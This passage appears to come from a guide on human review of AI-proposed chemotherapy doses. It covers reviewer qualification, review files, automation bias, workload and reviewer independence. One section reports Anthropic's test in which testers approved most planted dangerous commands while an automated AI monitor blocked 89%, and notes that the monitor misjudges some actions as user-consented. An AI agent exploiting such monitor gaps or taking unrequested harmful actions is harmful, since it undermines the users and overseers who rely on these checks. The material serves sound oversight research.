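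The trial didn't measure why. Sánchez suggests that checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one, whereas a radiologist can check a marked spot on a mammogram by looking at it. Nobody has tested this explanation, but if it is right, a weaker reviewer is most useful where checking an answer is easier for her than producing it.

Reviewers who are less accurate than the system can still prevent harm, as long as their answers don't automatically replace the system's. Suppose pharmacists working unaided get 5% of doses seriously wrong, and the system gets 2% seriously wrong. Over 1,000 doses, patients would receive 20 seriously wrong doses if the system worked alone, and 50 if the pharmacists' figures always replaced the system's. If the pharmacists could only approve or reject the system's doses, and caught 70% of its errors, patients would receive six. A false rejection would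 delay a patient's dose, but the patient wouldn't receive the pharmacist's wrong figure. Reviewers therefore shouldn't have to outperform the system to qualify, but they should have to catch enough of its errors to justify the delay.

If her catch rate falls too low for that, the hospital can narrow what it asks her to check. Even if she can't improve on the system's choice of dose, she may still notice that the kidney result is old, or learn from the nurse that the patient has stopped eating. Ordinary software can recalculate the Calvert formula without AI. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on AI in software security, Ghanem (2026) argues more generally that conventional tools and different AI models can provide independent checks for the kinds of fault they cover. He argues that people keep the authority to decide what the system should do, the accountability for it and the power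 to stop it. He presents his central claims as hypotheses that others still have to test.

The hospital should also track how often its reviewers stop an error and how often they delay a correct dose. If they rarely stop errors and often cause delays, it should remove the gate and tell patients that no pharmacist checks each dose. Some medical AI already works this way. In a trial of 900 people with diabetes, cited by Sánchez, a system screened for eye disease without a specialist checking its results and met the targets set in advance with the American regulator. The people who supervise such a system need a different qualification from the pharmacist's. They must be able to interpret error rates across thousands of patients and recognise when to switch the system off. The Epic Sepsis Model lacked this check for a long time.

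### The hospital's qualification record

The invented hospital has eight pharmacists who review chemotherapy. It keeps a record like this for each of them:

| Requirement | Evidence | When it lapses | How she restores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided skill | Calculates at least 19 of 20 past doses correctly | After 12 months, or on a failed test | Retrains and passes with new cases |
| Unaided practice | Works out 30 live doses a quarter before seeing the proposals | At the end of a quarter with fewer than 30 | Makes up the missing doses under supervision |
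| Recent reviewing | Completes at least 100 full reviews a quarter | At the end of a quarter with fewer than 100 | Completes 20 reviews under supervision |
| Knowledge of the AI system | Rejects at least 11 of 20 wrong proposals and approves at least 18 of 20 correct ones | After 12 months, on a failed test, or when the system changes significantly | Studies the new failures and passes a new test |
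| Current facts | Takes the handover and opens new results for each patient | At the end of the shift; for a patient, when a new result arrives | Takes a new handover; opens the result |

The software chooses the 30 unaided doses at random from those that need a full review, so that nobody can pick the easy ones. It shows the pharmacist the AI system's figure only after she has entered her own. If the two differ by more than a set margin, the dose stays on hold until she and the oncologist have found out why. This lets her practise on real cases without putting patients at extra risk, and she learns about her mistakes the same day. Eight pharmacists review 240 unaided doses a quarter. If each dose takes 15 minutes, the team spends about 40 minutes a day on unaided practice, which the hospital has to include in the rota.

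The software checks the record each time a pharmacist tries to approve a dose. If any line has lapsed, she can still read the proposal and raise a concern, but she can't approve it, and no manager can override the block. The hospital also keeps her test papers and answers so that anyone investigating a wrong dose can see what she had shown she could do. Nuclear plants must likewise keep an operator's test papers and answers until the operator's licence is renewed.

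A significant update to the AI system would make all eight pharmacists' qualifications lapse on the same day. The hospital should therefore test them on the new version before it goes live and keep the old one running until enough of them have passed to cover every shift. When a pharmacist fails a test, a qualified colleague should review any doses she has already approved that patients haven't yet received.

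## What the reviewer sees, and in what order

A qualified pharmacist can still approve a wrong dose if the hospital shows her only the AI system's proposed dose and a paragraph justifying it. The specification should therefore list everything the reviewer receives about a proposal (the review file) and the order in which she sees it.

### What goes into the file

The file for each dose needs seven things:

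1. The exact action and the versions of the data and the AI system, because the pharmacist's approval covers nothing else.
2. The raw evidence, such as the dated laboratory results. Without them she can't check anyone's summary.
3. What the AI system did not have, such as a result that the laboratory filed later or a note the system can't read. An ordinary screen doesn't mark missing facts, so she is unlikely to notice them.
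4. The alternatives, including a lower dose and waiting a day. If she sees one figure, she may ask only whether it looks reasonable.
5. The AI system's known error rate on similar cases, which tells her where to look hardest.
6. The evidence against the proposal, because the oncologist has already supplied the case for it.
7. The cost of delay. She can't sensibly reject a doubtful dose without knowing whether the patient can wait until tomorrow.

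The raw evidence belongs on the same page as the proposal, because few people follow links to it. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study in which people opened any of the sources behind an AI answer only 22–28% of the time. Warren's team put the evidence on the task screen and asked 208 online workers whether to use an AI system's verdicts on factual claims or do more research. Participants named the evidence as their most useful source whether the AI was right or wrong. They used the evidence less when the screen also showed an AI-written explanation.

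At least one of the alternatives should come from someone other than the AI system. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), researchers gave people a model's top two answers to 122 questions on which the model had low confidence. This made people much more accurate on the 46 questions the model had got right, but didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy on the 76 it had got wrong.

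The error rate shown to the reviewer has to come from cases like the one she is reviewing. The hospital's AI system is wrong on 2% of doses overall, and a pharmacist who sees that figure may relax. But suppose pharmacists found serious errors in 12 of the last 80 proposals for patients with a newer kidney test than the one the system used (another invented figure). That is 15%, and a pharmacist who sees it knows to check the kidney test. The true rate is at least that high, because the count leaves out errors nobody found.

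### When the AI system writes the file

Having the AI system write the whole file would be easy, but the file could repeat the system's mistakes. Suppose the system missed the carboplatin patient's new kidney result when it calculated her dose. It will probably miss the result again in the summary, and might write that her kidney function is stable and the dose unchanged. The pharmacist would then check the dose against the same outdated data used to calculate it, and find that they agree.

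Ghanem gives a formula for this problem. Let b be the chance that the system makes an error on a given case, and t the chance that the checker misses an error on that case. Then, across all cases:

share of cases with an undetected error = average b × average t + Cov(b, t)

The covariance, Cov(b, t), is positive when the checker tends to miss errors in the same cases where the system tends to make them. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 patients have a recent change in kidney function, and the system gets 11 of their doses wrong, along with 9 of the other 900. A pharmacist who sees the raw results misses 30% of both kinds of error, so 6 of the 20 wrong doses get through. If she relies on the system's summary, which leaves out the new kidney tests, she might miss 90% of the kidney errors and still 30% of the others. About 13 wrong doses then get through. Multiplying the system's average error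 rate by her average miss rate across all patients would have predicted only 7, and the covariance accounts for the rest.

A second AI model may not solve this. Ghanem cites Panickssery and colleagues, who found that language models recognise and favour their own text, and Goel and colleagues, who found that different models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. Models from two suppliers may also have learned from much of the same data.

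Ordinary software should therefore copy the results and their dates directly from the record, and list everything staff added after the AI system read it. The oncologist should write the alternatives and the strongest reason not to give the dose. Any text the AI system wrote should be labeled as such and come last. The pharmacist also needs access to the full record, because the software will list only the kinds of change that somebody thought to include.

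### How a wrong recommendation affects experts

Even with a complete file, the pharmacist may judge the evidence differently once she has seen the AI system's answer. The best-known study of this effect is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

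| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures probably don't predict how often radiologists make mistakes at work. As Sánchez points out, the AI was simulated, the ten correct suggestions served to build trust in it, and its error rate afterwards was high. The radiologists also never read the mammograms unaided, so the experiment can't show how many of the 12 they would have got right alone.

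Later studies included unaided readings. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI. Where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers gave a rating of "unremarkable" in 19 of 30 readings without AI and 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers gave that rating in 19 of 30 both times. This result is more encouraging about experience than the mammography result, though each figure comes from only 30 readings.

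In the British study, ten breast-screening readers used a commercial AI product and missed more cancers when the AI had missed them too. False alarms did less harm, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. On healthy women's mammograms that the AI had wrongly marked, readers were correct 39% of the time with AI and 21% without. They had read the same cases without AI six weeks earlier, so practice may explain part of the gain. The AI also showed a suspicion score beside each mark, and low scores may have reassured readers.

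If pharmacists behave similarly, a missing warning is more dangerous than a false one, which is another reason to list what the AI system did not have. But the list has to stay short, since the breast-screening readers took a median of 25 seconds on cases with no AI marks and 34 seconds on cases with four or more.

### Whose judgement comes first

The hospital could show the recommendation at once, have the pharmacist record her own judgement before revealing it, or reveal it only if she asks. Buçinca and colleagues' *To Trust or to Think* (2021) compared these three designs and a fourth that made people wait 30 seconds for the recommendation. The researchers analysed the answers of 199 people recruited online, who looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

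When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion and explanation at once found the right ingredient only 8% of the time. People who had to answer first, ask to see the suggestion, or wait for it found the right ingredient 27% of the time, with no detectable difference among the three methods. People with no AI found it 49% of the time, so these obstacles recovered just under half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice. Across all the questions, the AI helped people about equally with or without an obstacle.

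Participants found the designs with obstacles more complex. Those who trusted the AI more, or liked using it more, did worse when the AI was wrong. A hospital that chose its screen based on which one pharmacists preferred might therefore pick a dangerous one.

Later trials studied professionals and trainees instead of online workers. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 70 American doctors worked through up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) randomised 240 trainee teachers, 160 of whom received AI advice on classroom problems, half of it misleading.

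| Trial and measure | Recommendation first | Own judgement first | Could chance explain the difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan: correct answers, misleading advice | 37.3% | 53.5% | Very unlikely |
| Yan: correct answers, good advice | 66.2% | 65.2% | Yes |
| Fogliato and colleagues: AI-flagged findings that radiologists also reported | 71% | 65% | Possibly |
| Fogliato and colleagues: average time per X-ray | 191 seconds | 189 seconds | Yes |
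| Everett and colleagues: overall score | 85% | 82% | Yes |
| Everett and colleagues: average time per case | 631 seconds | 688 seconds | Yes |

Judging before seeing the AI's advice helps when the advice is bad, but can lead to worse decisions when it is good. The veterinary AI was more accurate than the radiologists, but those who judged first changed their minds on only 5% of the findings where it disagreed with them. They also rated it less useful. Everett's team planted no errors, and GPT-4 alone scored close to 90%. Doctors who saw its answer first did 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps, which would determine a patient's treatment. They may also have been faster. When the researchers excluded six doctors who hadn't followed the instructions, judging first took 92 seconds longer per case, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

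So the right order depends on how often the system is wrong and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose pharmacists responded to advice as Yan's trainees did. Over 1,000 doses, 20 of them wrong, judging first would produce about three more correct decisions on the wrong doses and about ten more mistakes on the correct ones. The ten extra mistakes come from a difference of one percentage point, which may be due to chance. Even if the difference is real, a mistake on a correct dose usually means a few hours' wait, whereas a mistake on a wrong one can kill, so chemotherapy pharmacists should judge first. Where delay is as dangerous as error, the recommendation should probably come first.

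The pharmacist could choose which kidney result to use and let ordinary software calculate the dose. If that takes 30 seconds per review, it adds about 25 minutes a day across the hospital's 49 full reviews. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* offers some support for this approach. People who answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the model's answers didn't show the same pattern of gaining only when the model was right.

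Recording her judgement protects the patient only if something happens when it conflicts with the proposal. In 10.3% of the cases with misleading advice, Yan's trainees who judged first gave up a correct answer for a wrong one. People who feel sure of themselves have the opposite problem of keeping a wrong answer when the advice is right. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 people answered questions before seeing an AI's answers. When the two differed, they adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time if they had been least confident and 35.9% if they had been most confident. Confidence still predicted whether they switched after the researchers allowed for whether the AI was right. In every full review, the hospital should therefore keep the dose on hold when the reviewer's judgement and the proposal differ greatly, as its rule for unaided practice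 requires.

The AI system shouldn't see the pharmacist's figure either. Everett's team told GPT-4 to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answers, but those answers still influenced it. In a sample of cases where it had received them, its own list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it went first. If the hospital's system recalculates a dose after receiving the pharmacist's objection, its agreement with her is weak evidence that she is right.

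Revealing the recommendation only on request doesn't suit an approval gate, because the pharmacist can't approve a dose she hasn't seen. The hospital can still hide the AI system's explanation until she clicks a button.

### Explanations and confidence scores

According to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Dratsch suggested in 2023 that showing users the probability of each AI output and teaching them how the system reasons could reduce automation bias. Later experiments give only limited support to such remedies. The European Data Protection Supervisor calls it a flawed assumption that transparency and explainable AI improve oversight, but still recommends that systems explain their decisions.

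An explanation can sound equally good whether the answer is right or wrong. For example, "The dose follows from a filtration rate of 90" sounds logical if nobody mentions that the rate has changed. In one experiment summarised in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), explanations made people accept more correct advice but didn't help them reject incorrect advice. Hedged wording made people accept less advice overall without making them more accurate.

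Explanations can also reassure people who don't examine them. Users in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) welcomed explanations and looked at them, but accepted about as many recommendations as before and felt no more confident in their decisions.

Confidence scores have a similar effect. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives results from what appears to be the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues. People felt slightly surer of their decisions when the AI reported high certainty, although the researchers varied its certainty independently of whether it was right.

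A score is useful if it is calibrated, meaning about 90% of answers scored at 90% are correct. But a system can be calibrated on average and still give the carboplatin dose a high score, because the score can't reflect a test the system never received. People also respond more to observed accuracy than to stated confidence, according to research by Rechkemmer and Yin described in *Referential Uncertainty*. That favours putting the measured error rate in the file instead of the system's own score.

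The system could also give no answer when it is unsure. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), this made experts more willing to accept the advice they did receive, and non-experts less willing. Pharmacists might therefore approve the remaining proposals too readily, including the wrong ones.

Explanations help more when the reviewer can check them. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied people answering questions with AI and found that explanations citing specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching between a person's own answer and the AI's by 12%. It also cites work by Vasconcelos and colleagues, who found that showing where and why an AI might fail improved people's decisions more than general accounts of its reasoning. For a chemotherapy dose, "I used the kidney test from three weeks ago" is a better explanation than three paragraphs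 on the Calvert formula, because the pharmacist can check the date against the laboratory record in seconds.

### A review file for one wrong dose

Suppose the carboplatin patient's filtration rate has fallen from 90 to 35 millilitres a minute in three weeks, and the AI system proposes 575 mg again instead of 300 mg. A poor review file would look like this:

> **Carboplatin 575 mg, round 3, today. Recommended: approve. Confidence: 97%.**
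>
> The Calvert formula gives this dose for a target exposure of 5 and a filtration rate of 90. Kidney function is stable. The patient tolerated the same dose well in round 2.
>
> Buttons: Approve. More options.

The better file has two parts, and the second opens only after the pharmacist answers the question in the first. Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail.

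| Part 1: before the proposal | |
|---|---|
| Patient and treatment | Woman, 58, 70 kg; carboplatin, round 3 of 6, target exposure 5 |
| Kidney test three weeks ago | Creatinine 0.75 mg/dL, estimated filtration rate 90 |
| Kidney test today, 07:00 | Creatinine 1.94 mg/dL, estimated filtration rate 35 |
| Nurse's note today, 07:40 | Vomiting for three days and drinking little |
| Question for the pharmacist | Which filtration rate would you use, and how sure are you? |

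| Part 2: after she answers "35, fairly sure" | |
|---|---|
| Exact action | Carboplatin 575 mg by infusion, today at 14:00; AI system version 4.2, patient record as of 06:40 |
| Difference from her answer | Her filtration rate gives 300 mg; the proposal is 275 mg higher |
| What the AI system did not have | Today's kidney test and the nurse's note |
| Evidence against | Filtration rate down 61% in three weeks; an overdose could cause a dangerous fall in blood counts |
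| Alternatives | Give 300 mg; repeat the kidney test and decide tomorrow; reconsider the treatment |
| Known error rate | Serious errors in 12 of the last 80 proposals where a newer kidney test existed |
| Cost of delay | The oncologist expects little harm from waiting one day |
| Reason for the proposal | Oncologist: "Same dose as round 2" |
| AI system's explanation | Opens on request |
| Buttons | Approve, reject and escalate, all the same size |

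The nurse's note makes dehydration a more likely cause of the new result than a lab error. The pharmacist rejects the dose as out of date and asks for another kidney test, because even the estimate of 35 is unreliable while creatinine is changing this fast.

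## How much time each review needs

In the invented hospital, a pharmacist takes six minutes to review a file like the carboplatin patient's. A real hospital would have to measure how long its reviews need to be. It could give pharmacists past proposals, some of them wrong, and see how the share of errors they catch changes with the time they take. If that share rises until about six minutes and then levels off, the hospital should plan its staffing around six minutes per review.

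### The day's workload

Reviewing all 120 proposals takes 12 hours a day. Reviewing only the first and changed doses takes 3 hours, plus half an hour if a second pharmacist also reviews the first doses. The hospital's safer sorting rule sends 49 doses to full review, and the reviewers have other work that the rota must include:

| Task | Calculation | Minutes a day |
|---|---|---|
| Full reviews | 49 × 6 | 294 |
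| Recording an answer before seeing the proposal | 49 × 0.5 | 25 |
| Second reviews of first doses | 5 × 6 | 30 |
| Unaided practice | About 2.7 × 15 | 40 |
| Total | | 389 |

The total is about six and a half hours. In an eight-hour shift that leaves an hour and a half free, which a manager may want to fill with other work. But the free time keeps the queue short. If proposals arrive at random and every review takes the same time, the average wait before a review starts is:

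wait = u × s / (2 × (1 − u))

Here s is the length of a review and u is the share of time the reviewer is busy. With six-minute reviews, a proposal waits an average of 4.5 minutes if the reviewer is busy 60% of the time, 27 minutes at 90% and 57 minutes at 95%.

### When proposals arrive together

The formula assumes that no hour is busier than another. In practice oncologists put most doses forward once the morning's blood results are in. Suppose one pharmacist starts at eight and reviews ten proposals an hour (ignoring the extra half minute for her own answer), and the 49 proposals arrive like this:

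| Time | New proposals | Reviewed | Waiting at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:00–9:00 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 9:00–10:00 | 18 | 10 | 8 |
| 10:00–11:00 | 14 | 10 | 12 |
| 11:00–12:00 | 5 | 10 | 7 |
| 12:00–13:00 | 2 | 9 | 0 |
| 13:00–16:00 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

These reviews fill only 61% of her shift, but a proposal that arrives at 11:00 waits 72 minutes for its review to start. The hospital's software alerts a second pharmacist when a proposal has been on hold for more than half an hour. If proposals arrive at even intervals within each hour, this happens with 28 of the 49.

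The hospital could put a second pharmacist on review from nine to eleven to cover the peak. That would remove the queue and take two extra pharmacist-hours a day.

Pharmacists could also review only first doses and changed doses. This would cut the number of proposals arriving for review in the busiest hour from 18 to about 11, and the queue would almost disappear without more staff. But nearly three times as many serious errors could reach patients as when pharmacists review every dose.

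A longer hold requires no extra staff time. The hospital would tell patients to expect their dose within two hours instead of one. This works here because the queue clears by one o'clock. It wouldn't work if the hospital sent all 120 doses to one pharmacist, who would finish 80 in eight hours and leave 40 for the next day. After five days, 200 proposals would be waiting. Asking oncologists to propose doses the evening before would also reduce the peak, but those proposals would lack the morning's blood results.

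A second pharmacist is the best of these options for chemotherapy, with a longer hold as the fallback when the second pharmacist is away. Without either, the first pharmacist will probably speed up. At three minutes per review, she could clear 20 proposals an hour and the software would show no queue, but nobody would know what share of errors she was catching. The specification should therefore state that when the queue grows, proposals wait longer and reviews keep their full length.

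### Anthropic's test of permission prompts

Software developers have recently provided some of the clearest evidence of what happens when people approve too many things. Claude Code, a tool from the AI company Anthropic, writes programs and runs commands on a developer's computer. In manual mode it asks permission before it runs a command or changes a file, so each prompt is a small approval gate. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval.

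The 97% is not enough to show carelessness, because most commands are harmless. Users may also reject a plan because they want something different, not because they have spotted a danger. But many users had clearly tired of the prompts. About 62% had at some point switched them off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text instructions that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks bypassed.

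Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study of whether people catch dangerous commands. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its automated check, an AI model that decides whether to block each action.

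| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped the command | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the automated check stopped 89%. Testers stopped about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The check's rate did not change with session length.

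Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in the result. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose from a bad command. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people. Some of those who got through 50 prompts may have been fast clickers from the start. Anthropic does not report whether it placed the commands at random or how often testers rejected harmless commands. The exact percentages may not hold elsewhere, but these weaknesses would have to be severe to explain a gap of 75 percentage points.

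### Replacing routine approval with automated checks

Anthropic made the automated check the default for most individual and team plans in August 2026, and announced in October that most of its Claude apps would follow. In a blog post, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) agreed that the check was better than constantly asking people to approve actions. He also pointed out that it would still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

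Anthropic's data from real use show a difference in the same direction as its experiment. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But Anthropic did not assign users to the two modes at random, so the two groups may have been doing different work. An AI model also graded the harm.

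How much the check improves on human review depends on how careful the reviewer was. An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported that the check missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions and blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary ones. The company called the switch "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approves every action by hand. In most of the misses it examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had consented to. Users are better placed to know what they asked for. In August, Anthropic still recommended that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems a business depends on.

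The evidence therefore supports automating the approvals that people already give without careful review and using the time saved to review high-stakes decisions properly. In the hospital, ordinary software could block any dose that is above a fixed limit or based on an old kidney test, as reliably late in the day as in the morning. It couldn't judge whether three days of vomiting make the new kidney result unreliable. The hospital should test the software on its own past doses first, because Anthropic's figures for computer commands can't predict how many errors a dosing check would catch.

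A tired reviewer adds little after an automated check. Of the 116 commands that Anthropic's check allowed, the testers stopped six, or about 5%. A good check also makes the remaining errors rarer. If software stopped 89% of the hospital's wrong proposals before the pharmacists saw them, only about one in 450 of the remaining proposals would be wrong, and people often miss things that rare.

### Why people miss rare errors

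Psychologists have studied this problem mainly through visual search, in which people look for a target such as a knife in a scanned bag. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) started much of this research. When the share of images containing a target was cut from 50% to 1%, detection fell from about 93% to 70%, according to *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

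Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare, even in their normal work. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) describes a study that added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months. Cancer was present in about 1% of the mammograms the radiologists read in that period, and they missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of the 14 radiologists later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half had cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six.

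Rarity may not explain the whole gap, because the laboratory differed from the clinic in other ways. For example, the radiologists knew they were in a study, and no patient's treatment depended on their answers. But Evans and colleagues couldn't have put cancer in half of the clinic's mammograms without the radiologists noticing.

People seem to miss rare targets mainly because they demand more evidence before reporting one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity made people much more inclined to answer "nothing there", but had no consistent effect on their ability to tell targets from other objects. There was no significant difference between novices and professionals. Small studies reported the largest shifts, which may mean that journals were more likely to publish striking results.

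If pharmacists behave the same way, one who has approved 60 correct doses in a row might dismiss an odd kidney result as a laboratory quirk, even though she would have questioned it if half the doses had been wrong. But these experiments tested visual search, so they can't show how large the effect would be in dose review.

Bored reviewers may also miss rare problems because their minds wander. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls and regularly asked whether they had been thinking about something else. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the increase in misses when targets were rare, though the researchers concluded that rarity probably also had some direct effect. When there was no T to find,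 people whose minds had wandered took slightly longer to say so. A pharmacist who keeps a file open for six minutes may therefore have spent part of that time thinking about something else.

This is one reason not to rely on software that locks the approve button for six minutes. Another is that forcing people to respond more slowly did not help them find rare targets in experiments summarised in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Neither did having two people search together. Of seven remedies, only adding short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether each answer was right worked, and this also produced more false alarms. Feedback on ordinary cases may instead lead people to miss more rare targets. In the analysis by Caruso and colleagues, rarity shifted people's answers more when they received feedback after every case, probably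 because the feedback mostly confirmed that there was nothing to find.

The hospital could try a short practice set before the morning peak, using past proposals, half of them wrong. Its sorting rule may also help. If only 0.2% of the 81 unchanged doses that meet the rule's conditions are wrong, the 49 doses under review contain about 2.3 of the day's 2.4 serious errors. The pharmacists would then find an error in about one dose in 22 instead of one in 50.

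### What hospital alerts show

Hospitals have long had a similar problem with the warnings that appear when a doctor orders a drug, which the doctor can override to place the order anyway. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of warnings. Many overrides were sensible, for example because the patient had already taken the drug safely. The share that expert reviewers judged appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%.

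The kidney warnings are the most relevant to carboplatin. In one of the studies, doctors overrode 78% of the warnings about doses for patients with poor kidney function, and reviewers judged only 29% of those overrides appropriate. Five of the 23 studies looked at harm from drugs, and all five found more of it after inappropriate overrides.

The number of warnings per decision seems to matter more than the total amount of work. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, analysed three and a half years of records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners in and around New York. They studied drug warnings separately from reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug warnings. They were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each extra reminder per visit,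 and they also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats for the same patient.

Clinicians who saw more patients or had more visits in a year were no less likely to accept reminders, and acceptance of new reminders didn't decline over the following months. These findings are compatible with the steep decline in Anthropic's experiment, because that decline happened within a single session, and annual totals can't show whether a doctor pays less attention at the end of a busy afternoon. The study was also observational, so complicated patients could have caused both the extra reminders and the lower acceptance.

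For the hospital, this favours one decision per dose over several small ones. If the pharmacist had to confirm the drug, amount, fluid, infusion rate and time separately, 49 reviews would produce 245 prompts a day. The review file should put all five on one page and leave out warnings a pharmacist has already dealt with, unless new data have made them relevant again.

### Protecting the reviewer's attention

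Scheduling six minutes for a review does little good if the pharmacist spends two of them on the phone. American nuclear regulations address this problem for alterations to a reactor's core, such as loading fuel. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Facility licensee requirements*, a suitably licensed operator must directly supervise the work, and the company running the plant must not assign that person any other duties during it. The rule makes an exception for reactors that can refuel while operating at power.

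Aviation has a similar rule, 14 CFR 121.542, which pilots call the sterile cockpit rule. During critical phases of flight, the crew of an American airliner may perform only the duties that safe operation requires, and the airline may not require any others. Critical phases include taxiing, takeoff, landing and all other flight below 10,000 feet except cruise. The rule also forbids distractions such as meals and non-essential conversation during these phases.

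Both rules protect the worker and bind the employer, which is more useful than telling people to concentrate. The hospital's specification could likewise forbid managers from giving a pharmacist other work while she is on review duty. A colleague would answer the phone and interrupt her only for an emergency or for news about the dose she is reviewing.

The hospital could also divide review duty into two-hour blocks of up to 20 doses and rotate them among its eight pharmacists. None of this research establishes two hours as the right limit, and the hospital can't base one on Anthropic's figure of 50 prompts, because approving a command is a much smaller task than reviewing a dose. The hospital would have to compare catch rates early and late in a block and shorten the blocks if the rate fell. If an emergency pulls a pharmacist away during a review, the software should close the file without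 recording a decision, and she should start the review again when she returns.

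## Making the reviewer independent

Even with six uninterrupted minutes to review a dose, a pharmacist might approve one she doubts because the oncologist who proposed it writes her annual appraisal, or because she suggested the figure herself over the phone. The specification therefore has to name the people and interests that must have no influence over the reviewer, in terms an outsider could check.

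Ghanem cites IEEE 1012, a software verification standard under which checkers count as independent only if they have technical, managerial and financial independence. Roughly, this means they didn't build the software, don't answer to the managers who want it finished and don't depend on those managers for their budget. Reviewers of an AI-drafted proposal also need to be independent of the data and the AI model behind it.

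| Independent of | Rule the hospital can check | How people evade it |
|---|---|---|
| The work | The software refuses an approval from anyone who proposed, calculated or edited the dose | The pharmacist suggests a figure by phone and the oncologist types it in |
| The manager who wants it finished | Nobody responsible for the clinic's throughput sets her pay, rota or appraisal, or can reverse her rejection | The reporting line changes on paper, and the old manager keeps giving the orders |
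| Money tied to the outcome | Her pay doesn't depend on how many doses she approves or how fast | Managers pay no bonus but circulate a monthly table of reviewers' speeds |
| The data and AI model | She sees the raw results, and any checking software uses a different method from the AI system | The hospital buys a second product that runs on the same AI model |

The rule about the reviewer's own work complicates the carboplatin case. The pharmacist rejected 575 mg and got 300 mg using her own figure for the patient's filtration rate. If she tells the oncologist to prescribe 300 mg and he does, she will be reviewing her own figure. She can avoid this by telling him only that the kidney result is out of date and letting him recalculate. If she does supply the dose, one of the other seven pharmacists should review it. The software can't detect whether a pharmacist supplied a dose by phone, so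 the hospital would also have to ask a few oncologists each month where their figures came from.

### How airlines inspect their own maintenance

American airlines employ both the mechanics who repair their aeroplanes and the inspectors who check the repairs. Suppose a mechanic replaces a cable that moves a control surface on the tail. Under eCFR's *Maintenance, Preventive Maintenance, and Alterations*, the work goes like this:

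1. Before anyone touches the aeroplane, the airline's manual lists the jobs that need a separate inspection. They must include any job that could endanger the flight if someone did it badly or fitted the wrong part.
2. The airline keeps a list of its inspectors by name, with the inspections each may perform, and gives each of them written limits on their authority.
3. The mechanic fits the cable and may not inspect it.
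4. A qualified inspector from the list checks it. At that time the inspector must be "under the supervision and control of an inspection unit".
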